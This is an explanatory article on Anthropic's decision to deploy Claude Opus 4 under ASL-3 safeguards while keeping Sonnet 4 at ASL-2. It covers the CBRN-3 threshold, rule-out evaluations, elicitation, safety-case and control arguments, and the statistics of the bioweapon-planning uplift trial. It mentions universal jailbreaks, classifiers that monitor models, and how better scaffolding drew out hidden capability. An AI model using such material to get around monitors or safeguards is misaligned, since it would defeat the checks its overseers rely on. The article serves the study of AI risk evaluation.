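# Why Anthropic could not rule out AI Safety Level 3 capability for Claude Opus 4 but did for Claude Sonnet 4

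## The two models and the decision of May 2025

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are large language models that Anthropic, an American AI company, released together on 22 May 2025. Each could answer immediately or first spend longer reasoning through a problem, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Opus 4 was the more capable model. At the launch, Anthropic called it the company's most powerful model yet and said that Sonnet 4 did not match it "in most domains". Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Opus 4 and $3 for Sonnet 4. Paying subscribers could use both models, but free users could use only Sonnet 4. Neither model is still in service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for both on the company's own platforms.

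Anthropic released the two models under different safeguards, which it grades by AI Safety Level (ASL). Until that day, every Claude model had run under the baseline, ASL-2. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, while Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic deployed under the stricter ASL-3 Standard, which is meant to keep people from using a model to build weapons of mass destruction.

To keep a model at the baseline, ASL-2, Anthropic's own policy required the company to show that the model fell well short of giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make such a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic judged that it could still show this. Opus 4 did much better on the tests that concerned biological weapons, and Anthropic judged that it could not show the same for that model. This is a weaker claim than saying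 that Opus 4 was dangerous. Billy Perrigo's *TIME* article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan added that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

General benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect this split, so the case for it had to come from tests built to assess ASL-3 capability. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Anthropic reported 72.7% for Sonnet 4 and 72.5% for Opus 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Opus 4 scored 74.9% and Sonnet 4 scored 70.0%, both without extended thinking.

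### The policy and its levels

Anthropic applied its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It first published the policy in September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. No law required the policy, and, as Perrigo pointed out, the company itself judges whether it has complied. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force at the launch, having taken effect eight days earlier, on 14 May. Its one listed change narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and the definition of a dangerous capability did not change.

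The policy pairs each Capability Threshold with an ASL Standard. The threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing protections would no longer be enough, and the standard sets the protections that must then apply. The levels therefore grade protections. Before October 2024 Anthropic also used them to grade models, and people still speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model", but under version 2.2 Opus 4 is a model *deployed under* ASL-3. The looser phrase can suggest that Anthropic had found the dangerous capability in Opus 4, which the company said it had not.

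Each standard includes deployment measures against misuse and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, runs automated checks for misuse, and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds separate AI classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also adds a continuing effort to find and fix "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards. For ASL-3 security, Anthropic described more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, including a rule that a second person must authorise any access to the weights.

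Above ASL-3 is ASL-4, whose requirements Anthropic had not yet written down in May 2025. The corresponding threshold concerns help to state weapons programmes with expert teams, and Anthropic ruled it out for both models. The policy also has thresholds for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic judged that neither model reached those, so its findings for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed on only one threshold.

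According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, the Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then made the decision. Anthropic also shared a report of the models' scores with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy.

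### The CBRN-3 threshold

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. It requires both the ASL-3 deployment and security standards for a model with this ability, because the ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and Anthropic sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

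An appendix to the same policy describes the ability slightly differently, as assisting significantly in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. Read literally, the "or" sets a lower bar, since help with obtaining a weapon would count even if the person could not then use it. Anthropic has used both versions in other documents without treating them as different tests.

A larger difficulty is that the policy attaches no number to the word "significantly". Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and instead kept a list of capabilities that would call for stronger protections. It treats that list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that pre-set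 capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

### The attacker and the baseline

Whether help is "significant" depends on its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. If people using only the internet score 20 out of 100 on a task, and people who also have a model score 40, the uplift is 2×. A model that knows a great deal gives no uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same material, but a model can give uplift even if everything it knows is public. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a good enough model might help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process, which a web page cannot do.

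Anthropic had in mind a person with money, up to a year to work, full access to the model, and no specialised expertise at the start. Kaplan's example, in Perrigo's article, was "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the work such a person would face as long, demanding in both knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and usually held up at one or more bottleneck steps. The experts whom Anthropic consulted thought that a model would add most by helping over a long period, through repeated exchanges. The test is therefore whether a model can guide a beginner through a series of steps at any of which beginners ordinarily fail. The ASL-3 safeguards do not aim to prevent a model from giving the chemical formula of a nerve agent,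 which is available in reference books.

Some of this was guesswork, and Anthropic listed several uncertainties that it planned to keep under review: how long someone would need access to a model before it made a difference, how many people might try to obtain a weapon, and how the complexity of doing so might change.

Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline for the comparison. Under the policy, it asks what an attacker could do with full access to the model, compared with what the same attacker could have done with the online resources of 2023. Had Anthropic compared each new model with whatever was available on the day of release, the baseline would have included its own earlier models and those of its rivals, and every release might have looked like a small step beyond the last. A fixed baseline captures the cumulative increase in risk, but it also means that a model can cross the line without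 giving an attacker anything that a competitor's product does not already offer. Anthropic said its purpose was to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating as a whole. The comparison is hard to make in practice, as Anthropic acknowledged, because testers cannot give people today the internet as it was in 2023.

### Why the decision turned on biology

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published evidence concerns only biological ones, and readers can check only part of that argument. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on chemical weapons because it put biological ones first. It relied instead on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. It also ran no tests of its own on radiological or nuclear weapons. Since February 2024 it had worked on those with the National Nuclear Security Administration,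 the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, which gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results.

Anthropic gave two reasons for these priorities. First, an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike a chemical or conventional attack. Second, advances elsewhere in biotechnology had made materials and equipment cheaper and easier to get, so a larger share of the difficulty for an attacker was now know-how, which language models supply. Anthropic considered the danger low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that its own staff disagreed about how large it was. The safeguards followed the same priorities, and at launch the ASL-3 classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

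### Which versions Anthropic tested

A released Claude model will refuse most questions about weapons, so testers who used only that version might mistake its refusals for inability. That mistake would matter because determined users sometimes get around a model's refusals, and someone who stole the model could remove them entirely. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to assume that both can happen, and to test models without the safety training that could hide their capabilities. Such a version, called a helpful-only model, follows instructions as the released one does but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

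Anthropic also tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at several points in their training, using saved versions called snapshots. For each model, it tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidates, with extended thinking both off and on where possible. Models do not improve evenly as they train, and some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests while others did better on hacking or working unsupervised. To be cautious, Anthropic included the scores achieved by any snapshot in the report to its decision-makers. The system card gives results for the final, deployed model unless it notes otherwise, so the public has seen a narrower set of scores than the decision-makers did.

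### Where the reasoning is set out

Anthropic made its case in three documents from May 2025. The shortest is the announcement that it was activating ASL-3. In it, Anthropic explained that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that it did not. The report on the safeguards gives the threat model and a fuller account of the decision on Opus 4. Before that testing was over, Anthropic had decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model whatever the results. The report mentions Sonnet 4 in only one footnote. Section 7 of the system card describes the tests and, for most of them, gives the method, the score that would have caused concern, and the result.

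None of the three is complete. Anthropic withheld some of its CBRN thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shared its complete assessment with the outside specialists and partners who tested the models before release. It also withheld details of the attacks it considered most likely, because it thought describing them might encourage someone to try.

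## What "could not rule out" means as a standard of proof

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) places the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. If the company cannot show that a model is far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it, whether the model did alarmingly well on the tests or the results were inconclusive.

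This kind of rule produces more false alarms but fewer misses. If Anthropic puts a harmless model under ASL-3, it uses computing power on classifiers and, as Anthropic conceded in its announcement, sometimes interferes with legitimate questions. If it leaves a dangerous model at ASL-2, people with little training might get serious help with a weapon. The second mistake is much worse, so it makes sense to lean towards the stricter standard. But the rule is only useful if some models can still pass, which depends on what Anthropic accepts as proof.

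### From a new model to a decision

Full testing is slow, so Anthropic first assesses whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model meets that standard if it shows either a gain of at least 4× in "effective compute" on automated tests in the risky domains, or six months' worth of improvements in finetuning (further training of a finished model) and elicitation. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to get a model's best performance.

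Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model at 4× does as well on the relevant tasks as the older model would have done with four times the training computation, even if the gain came from better algorithms. Anthropic calls measuring effective compute an open research question. It counts the six months in calendar time because it has no measure of how much finetuning and elicitation improve over that period. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders a full assessment.

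In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic must judge whether the model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These enhancements include better prompts, added tools and finetuning. They count as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic must therefore account for what outsiders, including any who had stolen the model, might add to it in the months after testing. The company admits that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

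The policy sets four criteria for this showing:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and most consequential combinations of attacker, method and missing capability, and that it has left no substantial risk untested.
- **Evaluations.** Its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Anthropic must also explain the results and check that they reflect the model's ability and not a flaw in the test.
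- **Elicitation.** Researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers must fail to get sufficiently useful results. They have to work on models without safety training and give them at least basic finetuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.
- **Forecasting.** Anthropic must estimate, informally, how far more training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

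Even low scores on every test would not satisfy these criteria if Anthropic had not convincingly worked out how an attacker would use the model.

Anthropic puts the findings in a Capability Report, where it has to argue that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold. If the argument succeeds, the model stays at ASL-2. If it fails, Anthropic must upgrade the model to the ASL-3 safeguards and, in parallel, confirm through a follow-up assessment that it does not need ASL-4. For biology, the policy defines the ASL-4 threshold as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

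*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the follow-up assessment at the time because Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 without having publicly defined it. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) had promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards and no longer had to be defined in advance. The objection is only partly right. Anthropic had published the higher capability threshold in March 2025, so it had a standard to measure Opus 4 against. But it had not published the safeguards it would require for a model above that threshold, so outsiders could not tell what Anthropic would have had to do if it could not rule out that Opus 4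 had crossed it.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Any model with the dangerous capability should pass a rule-out evaluation, so Anthropic infers that a model that fails lacks the capability. A pass is only weak evidence that the model has it, because a harmless model might pass too. A rule-in evaluation is harder, and only a dangerous model should pass it. A high score is therefore evidence of danger, but a low score is only weak evidence of safety. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are more complex to run and usually require trials with people.

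The policy uses the same reasoning for its thresholds on automated AI research. Anthropic may rule those out by showing that a model cannot yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at these tasks cannot replace a researcher, so Anthropic does not need to test directly whether it can.

A model can score too high on the easy tests for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3 capability, but too low on the hard ones to confirm it. One pair of virology tasks has a threshold for each, at 50% and 80%, and Anthropic treats a score between them as a reason for more evaluation. If the evidence as a whole is still inconclusive, the model is placed under ASL-3 according to Anthropic's policy. "Could not rule out" therefore covers everything from a model that narrowly missed clearance to one that Anthropic strongly suspected of being dangerous, and Opus 4's place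 in that range can't be determined from the phrase alone.

The "could not rule out" finding may also reflect where Anthropic put its effort. Before the launch, the company concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but not ASL-3 for Opus 4. It had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections. The results did give Anthropic cause for concern. It cited Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and wrote that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. Still, because the release did not depend on ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic had less reason to finish making that case.

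### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once, but to prove that the model lacks it, the developer has to show that nobody could get the model to use it with any prompt or tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers drew out the model's full ability.

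Their example comes from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory fault in software. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had ruled out the capability based on the first result would have been badly wrong.

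In 2023, Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what such models can do. Its public log of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

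If the standard were an upper bound on capability, no model could stay at ASL-2, and Anthropic would have had no more justification for clearing Sonnet 4 than Opus 4. But Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests can, in principle, assess the risk of misuse by people, because the testers then only have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs who lack resources and expertise, particularly if the testers have versions of the model without safety training. The CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with only basic technical training, which is the case where this argument is strongest. The argument still depends on keeping the weights secure, since anyone who steals them can work on the model as freely as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart also considered it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 would overlook important threats or fail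 to bring out what the models could do.

Anthropic's elicitation criterion is a comparison of this sort. The company has to show what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. That claim is narrower than one about everything the model could ever do, and evidence can support it.

A second difficulty remains even if the testers get a model to perform as well as it can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can observe whether an amateur with an AI model manages to build a biological weapon. Evaluators have to use a proxy, such as whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on part of the process. A model might answer such questions perfectly but fail to get a beginner through the laboratory work, or it might fail a narrow test but help in some way the testers had not thought of. Only the second case could lead Anthropic to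 clear a dangerous model, and better prompting would not reveal it.

### The argument from inability

Engineers in other industries have long written safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The case for keeping a model at ASL-2 resembles what researchers call an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction on it. Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that safety-case methods inspired its procedure for testing models.

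*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out what a developer must show to argue that a model cannot help cause a particular harm. First, a red team, made up of specialists who think and act like attackers, identifies ways of causing the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could help with any of them. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after being finetuned on them, that the finetuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use. Finally, the developer must argue that real attackers would not find much that the red team missed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) applies the same pattern to hacking, supporting each claim about the model with smaller claims, which are supported by test results.

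Anthropic's four criteria cover nearly the same points but are less strict about finetuning, which matters because a failed test is weaker evidence of inability if nobody has tried to train the model to pass it. Clymer and colleagues consider training a model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks the best available way to expose a hidden ability, although they add that researchers do not yet understand well when it works. Anthropic's policy requires only basic finetuning for general usefulness, and tells the company to consider what attackers might gain from more finetuning.

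Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but as poor at scaling to more capable systems. Once a model can do the proxy tasks, the developer needs another kind of argument. One option is what they call a control argument, that the developer's restrictions would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it. Anthropic made this change in May 2025. It argued that Sonnet 4 could not help enough to matter, while its case for Opus 4 relied on classifiers and security that would hold even if that model could. Anthropic has since met the same problem with its thresholds on AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out the lower one was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

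### How far is "sufficiently far"

Because tests can miss abilities, a developer needs a margin between a model's scores and the scores that would cause concern. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative margin above it. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can manage only the easiest version is still some distance from the dangerous task itself, and the developer can track how the margin shrinks from one model to the next.

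The first version of Anthropic's policy set this margin at about 6× in effective compute, meaning that tests were intended to trigger while a model was still that far below the level of real concern. Anthropic planned to test after every 4× increase, so a model that had just passed one round would be tested again before it reached that level. Within a year, the company found that it could not guarantee this margin. It reported in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain around the 6× figure, and that its techniques could not confidently predict any buffer. It removed the number, and since then the policy has only required a model to be "sufficiently" far below the threshold.

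Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such a buffer is reliable, whatever its size. It works only if weaker, measurable abilities appear well before the dangerous one. The two researchers see no good reason to assume this, since a single improvement in training or elicitation might bring out both at once.

Version 2.2 is not entirely consistent about the margin either. Its main text requires a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, so on a strict reading, a model just below the threshold would not qualify. But in a footnote to the same rule, Anthropic says only that the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training of a model that is "just barely below" until the ASL-3 measures are ready.

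### Who decides

Because no numerical threshold settles the question, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive have considerable discretion. In May 2025 they had the Frontier Red Team's report and the Alignment Stress Testing team's critique to consider, and Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. The policy requires the two officers to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company goes ahead, but the officers make the determination. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and either officer's judgement governs where its wording is unintentionally ambiguous.

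Because the report included every snapshot's scores, the best result by any version counted, which made ASL-3 capability harder to rule out. The highest of several scores tends to overstate what a typical version can do, but that is the safer error when the aim is to show that an ability is absent. Including every snapshot also guards against relying on a weaker version. On one of the virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final models did better than the helpful-only ones, so testing only helpful-only models would have understated the capability.

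These checks all happen inside the company or at its invitation. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedure, not whether it reached the right answer. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) lists competition between AI laboratories among the pressures that can deprive testing of resources or keep people from acting on a good result. Anthropic's two officers face that pressure whenever a model is ready for sale, and the policy's standard for their decision is whether the company can rule out the risk "to our satisfaction".

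### Obligation or choice

Anthropic's documents give two accounts, side by side, of why it placed Opus 4 under ASL-3. In one, Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 capability, so its policy required the stronger protections. In the other, it chose more protection than it knew the model needed, which the policy permits.

| Document | Wording that suggests an obligation | Wording that suggests a choice |
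|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | In a footnote, Anthropic may "choose to implement the Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic's announcement | Higher protections are "required" if a model is not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold | The policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" |
| Anthropic's report on the safeguards | "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Anthropic decided to act "preemptively" after releasing Sonnet 3.7 |
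| Anthropic's system card | "we were unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards" | "a precautionary, provisional action" |

In the press, Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 more as a choice than a requirement. According to Fortune (2025), a spokesperson said the company had not ruled out that ASL-2 would be enough for Opus 4 and was applying ASL-3 proactively.

The order of events explains most of the overlap. Anthropic voluntarily chose to use ASL-3 for its next most advanced model soon after it released Sonnet 3.7, before it had the final results for Opus 4. By the launch, Anthropic said it could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so the policy now required the safeguards it had already decided to use. Version 2.2 of the policy allows the company to deploy a model if it is far enough below the threshold or has the ASL-3 safeguards in place. It has no separate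 category for a model still under study, so a model with an unfinished assessment needs the safeguards just as one that failed the assessment does.

Whether ASL-3 was optional or required would have mattered if the safeguards had not been ready. If it had been optional, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 at ASL-2 and kept testing. Because it was required, Anthropic would have needed interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or passing certain subjects to a weaker model. If those had failed, it would have had to withdraw the model. It would also have had to pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security was in place.

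The two accounts also imply different conditions for returning to ASL-2. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy requires more, since a model just short of the threshold has not surpassed it but is not sufficiently far below it. If the obligation holds, Anthropic would have to show that Opus 4 is sufficiently far below the threshold, which it could not do in May.

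OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High, and that it was activating the safeguards as a precaution. Both companies therefore applied stricter protections without claiming to have found the capability. OpenAI presented this as a choice, as Anthropic did in its remarks to the press. But Anthropic had also written down beforehand what it would do if it could not rule out the capability. The same rule applied to Sonnet 4, which could stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic could rule out the capability, as it had failed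 to do for Opus 4.

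## Trials with people: whether Claude helped novices

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns what someone with basic technical training could do with a model's help. The most direct test is to give such people the model and see how much better they do than without it. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven of them in July 2025, it listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noted that OpenAI had run one with GPT-4, but that only Anthropic claimed to have run one with its current models.

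### A written plan in two days

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. A second group also had Claude Opus 4, and a third had Claude Sonnet 4 instead, both with the safeguards removed. Both Claude groups could turn on extended thinking and use Claude's Research tools. Everyone could use any other software they liked, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. The participants came from SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply contractors for AI work.

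Deloitte, a professional services firm whose biosecurity staff also questioned the models directly, graded the plans. Its detailed rubric covered the key steps in acquiring a weapon. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the scores measure only the quality of the written plans.

Anthropic called the trial controlled and the participants novices. It did not publish the rubric or describe the participants' education. It also did not say whether it assigned people to groups at random, or whether the graders knew which plans came from participants who had access to Claude. Such details can change the result in groups this small. If one member of a group of nine knows some microbiology and scores 50 points higher than a typical novice, the group's average rises by more than five points.

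| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |

Every participant in all three groups made critical failures, mistakes that would make a plan fail in practice. Anthropic later wrote in a post on biological risk that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the control group.

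A high score does not guarantee a workable plan. When Anthropic ran the trial on the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, one participant scored 91%, but nobody produced a convincing plan without a critical failure. The absence of such plans is little reassurance, because Anthropic had to show that its models were well short of giving significant help, and the count would probably stay at zero until a model was already past that point. The participants also had only two days, while the attacker Anthropic has in mind has up to a year to find and correct mistakes.

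Anthropic presented the result as a change from earlier research. In a similarly designed experiment from 2023, researchers had found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with only the internet. Anthropic wrote that by mid-2025 the models were "showing clearer warning signs".

### Two marks, one of them out of reach

Anthropic interpreted these scores using thresholds from its threat analysis. It put the acceptable limit at 2.8× uplift and estimated that a "total uplift" of at least 5×, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. A result between 2.8× and 5× would not be enough on its own to determine whether the risk was significant.

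With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to an average of 70%, and an uplift of 5× to an average of 125%. Ho and Berg pointed out that an average of 125% makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and that Anthropic had not given the range. If 100% is the maximum, a group whose members all wrote perfect plans would show an uplift of 4×, so no model could have reached the 5× mark in this trial.

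The alternative mark, a raw uplift of 0.8, might have been easier to reach, but Anthropic did not define the term. There are three plausible meanings:

- **The difference between the two average scores.** Opus 4 would have a raw uplift of 0.38 and Sonnet 4 of 0.17. The most any model could achieve is 0.75, because only 75 points separate the control group from a perfect score.
- **The difference divided by the assisted group's score.** Ho and Berg suggested this formula, although they found it less natural. It gives exactly 0.8 whenever the ratio is 5×, which may explain why Anthropic put the two numbers together. Opus 4 would have 0.60 and Sonnet 4 0.40, and the maximum is again 0.75.
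- **An average score of 80% in the assisted group.** In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had committed itself in advance to treating such an average as a sign of ASL-3 capability. A model could reach this mark, since it needs an uplift of only 3.2×. But a score is not an uplift, and Anthropic did not mention this criterion again for the Claude 4 models.

Under the first two meanings, Anthropic could use the trial to clear a model or leave the question open, but not to show that a model was dangerous. This is awkward because Anthropic normally relies on trials with people for its rule-in evaluations.

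The most likely explanation for the impossible number is that Anthropic took it from a different setting. The Sonnet 3.7 system card describes 2.8× and 5× as limits for a "real-world" uplift trial. Very few people would succeed in a real attempt to build a weapon unaided, so a fivefold increase is possible there. For example, the success rate could rise from one attempt in a hundred without a model to five in a hundred with it. An average mark on a written plan doesn't have that much room to rise because it can't exceed 100%, and the maximum uplift shrinks as the control group's average rises. If the people with only the internet had averaged 36% or more, even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would not have exceeded the 2.8× limit.

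Anthropic considered it conservative to apply real-world limits to a written exercise, because a real attacker would also need hands-on skill, materials and persistence, so uplift on paper probably overstates uplift in practice. That may be right, but the exercise could also understate uplift, because an attacker has to get through every stage of a weapons project. If, for illustration, there were two independent stages and the average scores were the chances of getting through each one, 6% of people with only the internet would succeed, compared with 40% of people with Opus 4 (an uplift of more than 6×) and 18% of people with Sonnet 4 (2.8×). The ratio of average scores can therefore be well below the ratio of success rates. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

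### Why 2.53× was too close

Opus 4's measured uplift was below the 2.8× limit, but Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It found that Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70×, did not meet the ASL-3 bar.

This is consistent with the policy, which requires a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. But Anthropic had not said in advance how far below 2.8× a model had to be, so readers have to infer the margin from its decisions. Anthropic had earlier accepted an uplift of about 2.1× for Sonnet 3.7 as compatible with ASL-2, but it did not accept 2.53× for Opus 4. The two figures are not on the same scale, so we can't conclude that the unwritten limit lies between them.

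A stronger argument for a margin is that the trial was too small to measure uplift precisely. Both ratios divide by the control group's average, so even a small error in it matters. If people like those in the control group actually average 22.5% rather than 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 is 2.8×, exactly at the limit. A difference of 2.5 points is well within the variation expected from eight to ten people. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8×, the control average would have to be 15%, ten points lower than Anthropic measured.

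Anthropic did not publish a range for either ratio. The ranges below are calculated from its published averages and depend on what the ± signs mean. Anthropic did not define the signs in the system card or in its later post on biological risk, which repeats the results. The figures after the signs might be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores varied, or the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty in the average.

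To get the range for a ratio, one divides the uncertainty of each average by that average, squares the two fractions, adds them, and takes the square root. This gives the approximate uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio. For Opus 4, if the ± values are half-widths, the fractions are 13/25 and 13/63, which combine to 0.56. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^0.56, or about 1.75, gives a range of 1.4× to 4.4×. If the ± values are standard deviations, one first divides each by the square root of the group size, assuming groups of nine, and multiplies the result by 1.96 to cover 95%.

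| If ± means | Opus 4, 95% range | Sonnet 4, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.7× to 3.6× | 1.1× to 2.5× |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |

If Anthropic reported standard deviations, the numbers support its decision neatly. The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8× and the range for Sonnet 4 stops short of it. If Anthropic reported half-widths, both ranges include 2.8×, and the trial on its own does not rule out an unacceptable uplift for Sonnet 4 at the usual level of confidence. (The ± signs are unlikely to be standard errors, the remaining common choice. The control group's scores would then have had a standard deviation of about 39 points, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 25.)

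Even with the wider ranges, the results for the two models differ. If the ranges are treated as describing how likely different values of the true ratio are, the chance that it was above 2.8× is about a third for Opus 4 and below 5% for Sonnet 4, whichever meaning the ± signs have. Whether a chance of a few percent is low enough to rule something out depends on the stakes, and Anthropic did not say what level of confidence it required.

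The trial is decent evidence that the version of Opus 4 people used helped them more than the version of Sonnet 4 did, and weaker evidence of where either one stood in relation to the limit. The comparison between the two models does not involve the control group. The two assisted groups differed by 21 points, and the 95% range excludes zero whether the ± signs are standard deviations (about 10 to 32 points) or half-widths (about 4 to 38 points).

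### The changed mark for Sonnet 3.7

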